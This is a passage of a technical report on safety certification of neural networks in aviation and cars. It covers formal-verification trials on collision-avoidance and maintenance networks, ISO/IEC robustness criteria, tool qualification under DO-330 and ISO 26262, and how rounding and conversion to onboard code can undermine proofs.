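The two probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard the current input is. If tests put the first factor below 10⁻³, and the developer can justify a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup has a fault, the product is below 10⁻⁶. A proof is the right kind of evidence for the second factor, but the one-in-1,000 figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

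### People as the safety barrier

Human supervision lowers the requirements on a component by making its failures less severe. Collins's altitude adviser is at level D because the pilot decides. In Pai's example, the pilot looking out of the window is the primary protection against entering a closed taxiway, and the network is an additional one. If the aircraft relied on the network alone, a missed sign would be much more serious and the permitted miss rate would be lower.

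Supervision works only if the person notices the problem in time to react. In the taxiing system, allowing for that reaction leaves the network little time to detect a sign. The aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres a second, and the system has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The design gives the pilot three seconds to react, which uses up 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine its 12 images. The images are so alike because they are taken within this short time.

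A pilot who has received reliable warnings for years may look for signs less carefully, which would weaken the primary barrier without any change to the hardware or software. Levy and Perl cite research that people who oversee fast automated decisions tend to trust them too readily. EASA recognises that applications overseen by a human user need new human-factors guidance. An applicant who relies on the pilot to catch errors therefore needs evidence about pilots, such as simulator trials in which the network gives wrong advice.

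### Records from service

Operational data is the only kind that is representative by definition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates three million hours in that time. If no failure occurs during the year, the operator can claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence, the fleet would have to fly for 1,000 years without a failure.

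The target for road vehicles is less strict. To show that it meets the European Union's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours, a fleet of 1,500 driverless vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would have to operate for almost seven years without a death. A large carmaker with hundreds of thousands of vehicles could collect the same evidence within weeks, but only by exposing the public to the risk it was trying to measure.

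Each retraining produces a different network, so strictly speaking the operating record starts again from zero. Developers who correct a weakness every few months may make the system safer but never build up a long record for any one version. Some failures also go unnoticed. If a network overlooks a sign and the pilot stops anyway, the miss is counted only if someone compares the recordings with what was really there.

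A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. In 2011 they suggested that society could openly accept a less demanding target for some systems early in their service life. That would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and engineers would no longer have to claim to meet a target that their evidence can't support.

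## What have trials of formal proof on avionics networks shown?

Tests, monitors and service records leave most of a network's possible inputs unexamined. For almost a decade, researchers have used verifiers to check whole ranges of inputs to experimental networks for collision avoidance, maintenance and structural analysis. They have proved properties over the full intended range for networks with three or four numerical inputs, but for networks with hundreds of inputs they have only established what happens close to individual test points. Engineers who built a camera-based drone detector under the draft ARP6983 did not attempt a proof of the network.

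### The first proofs on collision-avoidance networks

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that choose advice using a very large table of scores. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, needs at least 4 GiB of memory. A current flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network trained to reproduce the table needs far less memory, but it sometimes gives different advice.

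The ACAS Xu networks became the standard test case for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 of them, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. In 2017 the verifier Reluplex proved properties of early versions, including the one about turning right when another aircraft is on the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these properties sanity checks. Each concerns a single moment, so proving them doesn't show that the two aircraft will stay apart for the whole encounter.

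Some ACAS X systems were not public, so researchers built the experimental system VerticalCAS as an open imitation. Two studies in 2019 tested it against different properties, with very different results.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked nine networks for dangerous advice, meaning advice after which even the strongest correction one second later might come too late, although safer advice had been available. Each network had four inputs and six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The team split the problem into 42,032 queries, which Reluplex solved in 11 hours, finding counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or about 9%. Because Reluplex is sound and complete, its results for the other queries prove that they have no counterexamples.

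In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network's output was "clear of conflict". At least some of these were real faults, because a collision was imminent. Others arose because the property was too strict. In some places, the situations where only climbing is safe meet those where only descending is safe at a single point, and the network would have to switch its advice exactly there, which no approximation can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues therefore began to explore a weaker property that excludes situations with only one safe choice.

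Julian and Kochenderfer instead followed whole encounters. Their nine networks were smaller, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and they assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input range into 653,600 small cells.
2. Use the verifier ReluVal to find every piece of advice that a network could give somewhere in each cell.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later if the pilot follows any of that advice.
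4. Repeat step 3 until a near-collision becomes possible or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including a near-collision, no encounter that satisfies the assumptions can end in one. The proof succeeded after ReluVal answered 52.5 million queries in about five and a half processor-hours.

The result depends heavily on what the pilot does. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, near-collisions became possible because the networks kept reversing their advice. A rule against repeated reversals removed the problem.

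Analysing HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, took 227 processor-hours. Its original networks passed only if both aircraft kept exactly to the assumed turn rates, but retrained networks also passed with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when they allowed for a 5% error in the measured position. Failing to prove safety with this method does not show that a system is unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

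*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) later examined whole encounters using five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It reports that safety was guaranteed in every scenario it proposed, even with some uncertainty about the aircraft's starting position.

### Faults in a network that had already flown

Boeing trained a collision-avoidance network by trial and error in a simulator, a technique called reinforcement learning, so no table defined the right answer. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second. Boeing and Collins had flown it in a controlled test with two light aircraft, with a monitor and a backup planner to take over if necessary.

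The two companies then analysed the network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, but the distance between two turning aircraft depends on sines and cosines. The team therefore considered only the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, the minimum permitted distance. If both fly at the same speed, they start to get closer when the network's turn over the next second exceeds the difference between their headings, which is a linear condition. The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in a second, so the team examined only heading differences within 3 degrees, where its output matters.

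Marabou found violations at every intruder angle the team examined. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation by a Collins engineer (Cofer, 2023), describes the unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The simulator had probably produced too few such situations for the network to learn from.

The team also specified how the network should respond in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network violated the specification in five. It passed when the two aircraft flew side by side in the same direction, where Cofer reports that it always turns away if they are less than 2,750 metres apart. In a separate check of five individual inputs, one input needed a disturbance of only 0.02 on the network's normalised scale to change a strong left turn into a right turn.

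A short flight test had not ruled out these faults. Engineers can add the counterexamples to the training data, as EASA suggests for adversarial inputs. The successful proof covers only one angle to the aircraft's destination, because the team had to fix that angle in each analysis to keep the problem linear.

In an earlier study by Boeing and Imperial College London, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used the verifier Venus on two Boeing systems. They too both established the conditions under which the systems operate safely and found counterexamples.

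### Checking every entry in the table

When a table defines the correct advice, engineers can check a network against every entry. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this for open-source imitations of the horizontal and vertical ACAS X systems. They trained networks on the tables, ran them on every entry and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. They call the combination of networks and stored exceptions a safety net.

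In service, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry in the original table. It then checks whether that entry is a stored exception, and uses the network only if it isn't.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden layers per network | 3, with 100 neurons each | 5, with 100 neurons each |
| Table entries checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
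| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The complete system is right at every entry by construction, and a poor network only makes the list of exceptions longer. In the vertical system, the networks handle almost 98% of the entries but take up less than 1% of the memory.

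This is a proof by enumeration and needs no verifier, because rounding leaves few enough possible inputs to check one by one. Rounding also limits the guarantee, since the safety net uses the nearest entry for any value between two entries. The other aircraft's bearing, for example, is rounded to steps of 9 degrees, so the system may use a value up to 4.5 degrees off. The proof does not show whether the table's advice is still safe at the true bearing. The original ACAS X tables interpolate between entries instead of rounding.

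A 2021 predecessor did cover the space between table entries. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, a team divided a simplified version of the ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 boxes and used a fast verifier, DeepPoly, to check that the network's possible advice anywhere in a box agreed with the table. It then used slower, exact tools on the boxes DeepPoly could not decide, and the system stored table entries for any box without a proof. But the study covered only one value of the time to closest approach and held both aircraft at fixed speeds.

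Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net satisfies several of EASA's objectives. Their case is strongest for LM-04, on generalisation bounds, because the error is certain to be exactly zero at every table entry. It is also good for LM-10, on verification against requirements, because the table is the requirement. They trained and tested the networks on the same data. EASA normally rules this out for safety-related applications, but it is reasonable here because the system never has to handle an entry it hasn't seen.

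Their claim about LM-12, on stability, is weaker, because correct advice at every table entry doesn't show that the advice stays steady under noise. If a small measurement error moves the aircraft from one entry to the next, the advice may change abruptly, and the table itself may contain such jumps.

The real systems are also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in theirs. A computer could still check them all in hours at 20 microseconds per entry, the time the horizontal system takes. But if networks got the same 0.35% wrong, the system would have to store 4.2 million exceptions for each part of the table that size.

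### Proving an error limit region by region

Collins has developed a method for networks that approximate a known function of a few inputs. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how engineers divide the input space into regions and use a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each region. If a proof fails, they obtain more reference data for that region and split the region into smaller ones.

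Suppose a network has to reproduce R(x) = x² for x from 0 to 1, with an error of at most 0.2. Training has produced

g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions only rise, so their values at the two ends of a region limit them everywhere in between. The first few regions give these results:

| Region | Range of g | Range of R | Largest error not ruled out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
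| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | Split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.0625 | 0.125 | Proved |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.0625 to 0.25 | 0.1875 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | Split |

If the engineers keep halving each region that fails, they need two regions for the lower half of the range and seven for the upper half, where the functions are steeper. The true error never exceeds 0.0625, but this simple method needs small regions because it considers g and R separately.

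Once every region passes, the error limit holds across all of them. It therefore also limits the average error, the subject of EASA's LM-04, regardless of how representative the data are. Clavière reports that Collins used an abstract-interpretation tool to verify a network-based avionics function in this way.

As in the earlier grid calculation, engineers have to justify separately how much the reference can change between data points. Here they know that x² only rises.

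### Networks with hundreds of inputs

Dividing the input space quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, 2024) presents Airbus's work with a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it, so that airlines can tailor maintenance to each aircraft. The network is a surrogate for a slower numerical model, so a reference answer exists for every set of inputs. But it has 216 inputs, and splitting the range of each one in half would create about 10⁶⁵ regions.

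Airbus therefore examined local stability at 1,000 test points. For each one, the property was that the 81 predicted stresses would stay within set limits when the loads changed by up to 5%. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a research prototype with two hidden layers totalling 165 neurons and a procedure that applies three methods in turn:

1. An adversarial attack searches for a small change that breaks the limits.
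2. If the attack fails, a fast but incomplete verifier tries to prove that no such change exists.
3. An exact solver, based on mixed-integer programming, settles the points that remain.

The network was unstable at about 45% of the points. The attack alone found all of these, and the two proof methods showed that the other points were stable, which a failed attack can't establish. Running the faster methods first left few points for the exact solver and greatly reduced the computing time.

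Airbus then tried to improve stability through training. One approach adds the adversarial inputs to the training data. Another, certified training, uses a verifier to calculate limits on the outputs during training and penalises the network when those limits are too wide. On five troublesome outputs, certified training lowered the rate of successful attacks by 5–10% compared with earlier models. Some retrained models were stable but no longer accurate, so an applicant would need evidence of both stability and accuracy.

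EASA and Collins ran a trial on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. They published the results in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). The competition versions of the estimator have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe Collins's work on the estimator in more technical detail in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They wrote the estimator's requirements as mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity concerned the estimator's response to a steady trend in a wear indicator over time. These properties were meant to be global, but the team replaced each with a set of local properties around the test data points. They used an abstract-interpretation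 tool to try to prove each local property and simulations to search for counterexamples.

Verifying local properties instead of global ones leaves most of the input space unexamined. If a local region covers a tenth of the range of each of 400 inputs, it fills only 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the whole space. This fraction understates the coverage of realistic inputs, because real bearing signals also occupy a tiny part of that space. But nobody has an exact description of which signals are realistic, and without one a verifier can't cover them all. Kirov and colleagues left to future work the question of how well local properties substitute for global ones.

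EASA presented the project as a way to identify efficient means of compliance for its concept paper. It concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its key objectives, but that the tools had to scale better and needed further research for models with many inputs. Collins had used formal methods only for local evaluations of the bearing estimator, a limit that EASA later noted in Issue 02.

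### A camera-based detector without a proof

The drone detector in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* watches from the ground for intruders over a sensitive area. To find distant drones, it cuts each camera image into eight overlapping tiles of 640 by 640 pixels and passes them to a compact version of the YOLOv3 object detector. A colour tile of this size contains about 1.2 million numbers.

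The team followed part of the draft ARP6983 and gathered evidence about the operating conditions, the data, the network's performance and its implementation. Their most useful finding was that the drone was in a small area near the centre in 70% of the original images, so the network could have learned to look only there. The engineers created new images with drones in other positions, which more than tripled the data set. A proof of local robustness around the original images would not have exposed this problem, because the drones would still have been near the centre.

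Code that the engineers could easily trace back to the network's description ran too slowly on an ordinary processor to meet the 50-millisecond limit. A graphics processor met the limit, but the engineers could trace the code only as far as the manufacturer's drivers.

The requirements rule out a proof of correct detection. The detector must correctly classify at least 90% of nearby objects and 80% of distant ones, so its designers accept some errors.

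### Why global proofs need few inputs and a reference

The trials differ in what they covered and in what the evidence could be used for:

| Network | Inputs | Source of the right answer | What the analysis covered | Certification objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, whole encounters | 3 | Rules about safe separation | Global, under assumptions about the pilot and the other aircraft | None named |
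| Safety nets | 3 or 4 | A table | Every table entry | LM-04, LM-10 and others |
| Collins's avionics function | Few | A known function | Global | Generalisation |
| Boeing's collision avoidance | 8 | Expectations written by engineers | Parts of the input range and five local checks | Absence of unintended behaviour |
| Airbus's stress predictor | 216 | A numerical model | Local, at 1,000 points | Stability |
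| Bearing life | 400–800 | Recorded wear | Local, around test points | Stability, robustness and intended behaviour |
| Drone detector | About 1.2 million | Labelled images | No proof attempted | Draft ARP6983 |

Neither a small number of inputs nor a reference is enough on its own to prove that a network is right everywhere. Boeing's network has only eight inputs, but without a reference the engineers had to decide for themselves what it should do in each encounter. Their six scenarios could reveal faults but could not show that the network was right everywhere else. Airbus has a reference, but its network's 216 inputs are too many to cover. Camera networks have many inputs and no reference.

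Cofer makes the same distinction between simple and complex networks. Machine learning works best in perception, which is also the hardest function to verify. Proof is most practical for simpler tasks, where engineers already have alternatives to machine learning and use a network mainly to save memory or computing time.

In 2023, Cofer suggested that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could eventually support functions up to level A. Developers would have to use formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to argue that the networks have no unintended behaviour. EASA and the joint committee have not accepted this approach for level A or B.

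### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers a common set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, the problems included networks of very different sizes:

| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Bearing life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 6 minutes |
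| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 8 minutes |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 1 hour |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition, but the tools did not necessarily solve every problem about them. All 13 tools entered the ACAS Xu set, but only five entered the Collins Aerospace set, whose networks take as many inputs as one tile of the drone detector.

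The difficulty of a proof depends at least as much on the property being proved as on the number of weights. VGG16 has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but a typical verification problem for an image classifier concerns small changes to one picture. Being able to solve such a problem for VGG16 doesn't mean that a verifier can prove a property of the network for every image.

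Verification tools for small networks are becoming easier to obtain. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) is a worked example in a commercial toolbox, and it uses the verifier that won the 2026 competition. A team at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The 2026 competition also introduced a new format that lets a property refer to more than one network. Engineers need such properties to show that a converted network still matches the original, as EASA asks under IMP-06. But Ladner and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem, despite significant recent efforts.

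## What would make a verifier's answer usable as certification evidence?

A research trial can end when the verifier reports "proved", but an applicant who wants certification credit for that answer has to show more. The proved property has to express the requirement exactly. The regulator also needs grounds to trust the program that gave the answer, and DO-333's soundness condition covers only the method the program uses. Finally, the proof has to hold for the network running on the aircraft's or car's computer, which always differs slightly from the network the verifier analysed.

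### Stating the property

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 24029-2, explains how to choose and apply formal methods for proving that a network is robust. It describes four kinds of criterion:

| Criterion | What it asks | What the engineer has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the answer stay the same throughout a set of inputs? | The inputs, the outputs and the expected property | Slight noise never changes "no alert" to "alert" |
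| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | The inputs and the largest acceptable variation | Noise of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02 |
| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most? | The inputs and the expected order of importance, or a way to judge it | Runway markings matter more than clouds |
| Reachability | Can the system get into certain states over time? | The starting states and a model of the surroundings | No encounter ends in a near-collision |

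Each criterion applies to a whole set of inputs, which ISO/IEC calls a domain, rather than to a list of test examples. Engineers describe the domain by attributes with limits. A verifier can use these limits directly if they are ranges of numbers, as they are for a collision-avoidance network. One of the standard's examples is a face detector whose domain includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels that are more than 70% visible. As with runway images, no formula turns that description into an exact set of inputs for a verifier.

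EASA uses "stability" for every kind of network, whereas ISO/IEC recommends its stability criterion for decisions such as classification and considers its sensitivity criterion especially suitable for networks that calculate a number. An applicant who matches the two documents by their headings could therefore prove the wrong property. For example, a proof that noise never changes a stress estimate by more than 2% is a sensitivity result in ISO/IEC's terms, but it could support EASA's stability objective.

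A relevance analysis could expose a runway detector that relies on the clouds, a flaw that DO-333's dataflow check would miss. But its results are harder to use as evidence, because even if a tool calculates each input's influence exactly, whether the resulting ranking is acceptable is a matter of opinion. ISO/IEC acknowledges that two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable, and suggests that experts who disagree settle the matter by an agreed procedure, such as a vote.

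Reachability analysis covers the network and its surroundings over many steps, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof about whole encounters between aircraft. Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the surroundings. If that model includes chance, the result is a probability rather than a yes or no, and a probability may be easier to use in a system safety assessment.

### Methods and thresholds

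ISO/IEC covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking, and relates them to types of network. For a binarized network, in which every neuron's output takes one of two values, engineers can write an exact logical formula for the whole network and give it to a solver. Transformers are much harder to verify because their self-attention layers combine information from all parts of the input.

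One approach to verifying a recurrent network, which remembers earlier inputs, is to train a simpler "shadow" model to imitate it, then use model checking on the shadow. Using the result in a certification project requires care, because a property of the shadow carries over to the original only if the engineers can also limit the difference between the two.

Whatever its method, a verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Suppose an applicant runs one on disturbances of 1,000 test images and gets 930 proofs, 40 counterexamples and 30 inconclusive answers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps the applicant define what the verifier checked, but it sets no figure for the size of the disturbance, the number of images or the acceptable share of failures, so the applicant and the regulator still have to agree on these. The standard also doesn't require formal methods, which it presents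 as a complement to statistical analysis.

The related ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation for AI systems in general. ISO and IEC put a final draft to the vote in July 2025, but it went back to the committee in October. A second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026), was registered for formal approval on 6 February 2026. In August, ANSI's online store still listed that draft as the latest version.

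The July 2025 draft offers guidance without prescribing one approach for all systems, but part of that guidance could mislead an applicant. If a solver can neither prove nor refute a property, the draft advises engineers to strengthen the input condition, the output condition, or both, and try again. A stronger input condition admits fewer inputs. An engineer who couldn't prove f ≤ 1.5 for two inputs from 0 to 1 might succeed for inputs from 0 to 0.5, but the proof would not cover three-quarters of the original square. The certification file has to record the property the tool finally proved, and other evidence has to cover the rest of the requirement.

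### Qualifying the tool

In aviation, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a certification process and nobody verifies its output (Cofer, 2015, *Are You Qualified For This Position?*). Engineers therefore don't need to qualify a verifier if they use it only to search for counterexamples and confirm each one by running the network, but they usually do if they rely on the answer "proved".

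The rules are in DO-330, which the FAA recognises in its software circular as an acceptable method. EASA has harmonised its own guidance with that circular as far as practicable. DO-178C determines how thorough the qualification must be, from the most demanding tool qualification level, TQL-1, to the least, TQL-5:

| What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
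| Criterion 1: the tool puts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: the tool misses an error, and the applicant also used its result to justify omitting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: the tool misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier doesn't produce any airborne software, so criterion 1 doesn't apply. The choice between the other two depends on how much credit the applicant claims. Take a verifier that proves that a network's output never exceeds 1.5:

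- If the applicant uses the proof only to show that the network meets this requirement, criterion 3 should apply.
- If the applicant also cancels tests that serve another objective, such as tests of the compiled program on the target computer, criterion 2 applies.
- If the designers leave out a limiter that would have cut off outputs above 1.5, criterion 2 applies again, because the proof has changed the airborne software.

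Pothon (2013) explains the distinction in *DO-330/ED-215*. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification so that one can catch what another misses. Under criterion 2, the applicant removes a layer because the tool seems thorough enough to make it unnecessary, so an undetected fault in the tool does more harm.

For neural networks, the distinction between the two criteria makes no difference yet, because both lead to TQL-5 at every level allowed by the current cut-off at level C. This assumes that regulators will apply DO-178C's criteria to machine learning unchanged, though DO-330 leaves each field to set its own.

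### What qualification shows about a verifier

TQL-5 has modest requirements. The applicant documents what the tool must do for its user, checks that this description suits the credit claimed, and tests the tool in the environment where engineers will use it. TQL-5 does not require anyone to examine the tool's internal workings.

TQL-4 is harder to meet because the tool's requirements must cover everything it can do and give more detail about its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. Developers of research verifiers have had little reason to keep such records. Pothon says an applicant can either supply the missing records for a commercial tool or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit.

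Cofer argues that the requirements for verification tools are much less strict than formal-methods researchers believe. DO-333 requires the method to be sound, and the typical evidence of soundness is peer-reviewed papers. Tool qualification covers whether the program implements the method correctly.

A verifier could therefore meet both conditions, with a sound published algorithm and a program that passes every qualification test, and still give a false "proved" for an unusual type of layer. At TQL-5, the applicant relies on a finite set of tests of the tool to justify a proof about all inputs. The 3/n rule applies to those tests too, and it limits the verifier's error rate only for problems like those tested.

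Verifiers are also complicated programs. Many use general-purpose solvers, and *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* reports that the major SMT solvers, a common type, have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code. People still find bugs in mature solvers, and the presentation describes traditional qualification as infeasible for them. This is compatible with Cofer's more relaxed view if "traditional" means examining the code, which TQL-5 doesn't require. According to Pothon, DO-330 requires a check of a tool's interfaces to outside components only at TQL-1 and TQL-2, so at the levels relevant to a verifier, this check would not cover its link to a third-party solver.

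Formal-methods tools have rarely been qualified, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. NASA therefore paid Rockwell Collins, later part of Collins Aerospace, to simulate the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker for conventional designs, between 2014 and 2016. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that the work produced a complete qualification package. No product depended on the package, so no authority had to decide whether to give certification credit for it.

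### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262 deals with the same problem in its eighth part, under the name "confidence in the use of software tools". Engineers consider whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, they estimate how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect the tool's mistake. The two judgements together give a tool confidence level:

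| Could a tool fault matter? | Chance of preventing or detecting it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1, no qualification needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1, no qualification needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A faulty verifier can hide an error by reporting a false "proved". If engineers still run all the tests they would have run without the verifier, they could argue that the tests would probably expose a wrong answer and that the tool therefore needs no qualification. That argument is weak for a property that fails only on rare inputs. If the proof replaces the tests, little remains to catch a wrong answer, so the verifier would normally be classified as TCL3.

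The work needed to qualify a tool in the car industry thus depends on what else the company does, as it does under aviation's criterion 2. At TCL3 and ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard. It only recommends, without the "highly", a record of successful use and an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool. A carmaker that wanted to replace tests with a university's verifier would probably have to validate it, since few such tools are developed to a safety standard.

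### When rounding defeats a proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. The July 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, for instance, translates a network's neurons into equations over real numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. A small example shows that this can turn a true property into a false one:

g(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, for x from 0 to 1

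In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel and g(x) = x, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic will correctly prove that g is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The computer rounds the sum of 16,777,216 and any x from 0 to 1 back to 16,777,216, so the deployed network outputs 0 for every input. Any test with x above 0.5 would reveal this fault, which the proof does not cover.

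Nobody would deliberately train a network with such numbers, but less extreme cases occur in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard took a trained image classifier that a complete verifier had reported as robust around certain images, and found inputs inside the verified regions that the network misclassified. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave a wrong answer.

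Rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong in two ways. The verifier's own calculations may be slightly off, so that it reports an upper bound of 1.5 when the true value is 1.5000001. Its developers can prevent this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The deployed network also rounds, and even a verifier that calculates exactly won't account for that unless someone specifies how the network rounds. The draft describes solver-based methods as "potentially unsound in specific cases", and ignoring either kind of rounding can create such a case.

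A margin can protect a proof against rounding and other changes made in conversion. In the earlier false-alert example, the proved limit of 0.2 is 0.05 below the alert threshold, so the proof still holds if the onboard version's output never differs from the analysed version's by more than 0.05. The applicant therefore needs a reliable limit on that difference.

### From the trained network to the one on board

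Rounding is only one source of that difference. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, trace how a network changes on its way to an aircraft's computer. Engineers export it from the training program to an exchange format, usually ONNX, and a code generator turns the exported file into C code, which a compiler translates for the processor. Each step can alter the result, so Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, distinguish four levels of detail at which two versions can agree:

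- **Mathematics:** both versions use the same formulas over ordinary numbers.
- **Number format:** they also use the same formats, with a rule for results that don't fit. An 8-bit integer only goes up to 127, so someone has to define what 127 + 1 gives.
- **Order of operations:** they also add and multiply in the same order. With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).
- **Execution:** they also use the processor in the same way. A value may keep extra digits in one of the processor's registers and lose them when the compiler moves it to memory.

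A typical verifier proves properties of a network as a mathematical function, but the aircraft runs an implementation of that function. ONNX, a standard for describing networks, doesn't specify the model precisely enough to connect the two. Valot and colleagues find that it sometimes omits critical details even about the mathematics, and that it doesn't define what happens when a result doesn't fit its numeric format. A working group has begun work on a safety-related version with more precise definitions.

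Matching the original to the last bit would remove the problem, but it is costly, and training programs change regularly. Valot and colleagues instead calculate how much difference the requirements can tolerate. If f is the trained network, g the deployed one and R the correct answer, then

|g − R| ≤ |f − R| + |g − f|

One of their networks estimates an aircraft's weight. Its largest error on the test data is 0.55, on the network's own scale, and the designers allow 1.0, so conversion can add up to about 0.44. The tightest requirement, on how much of the variation in weight the network explains, allows a change of only 0.008. A network that barely meets its requirements leaves almost no room for conversion error, so engineers should plan for that error before they finish training.

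Valot and colleagues then measured the largest difference for this network and for one that calculates loads on the aircraft:

| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Loads network (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits | 0.02, fails | 0.01, listed as failing |
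| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, listed as failing |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

The two entries of 0.01 for the loads network are apparently listed as failures by mistake, since they are below the limit of 0.015. It is still clear that ordinary 32-bit code on the embedded processor was thousands of times more accurate than necessary, while some of the compact formats that save memory and time were not accurate enough.

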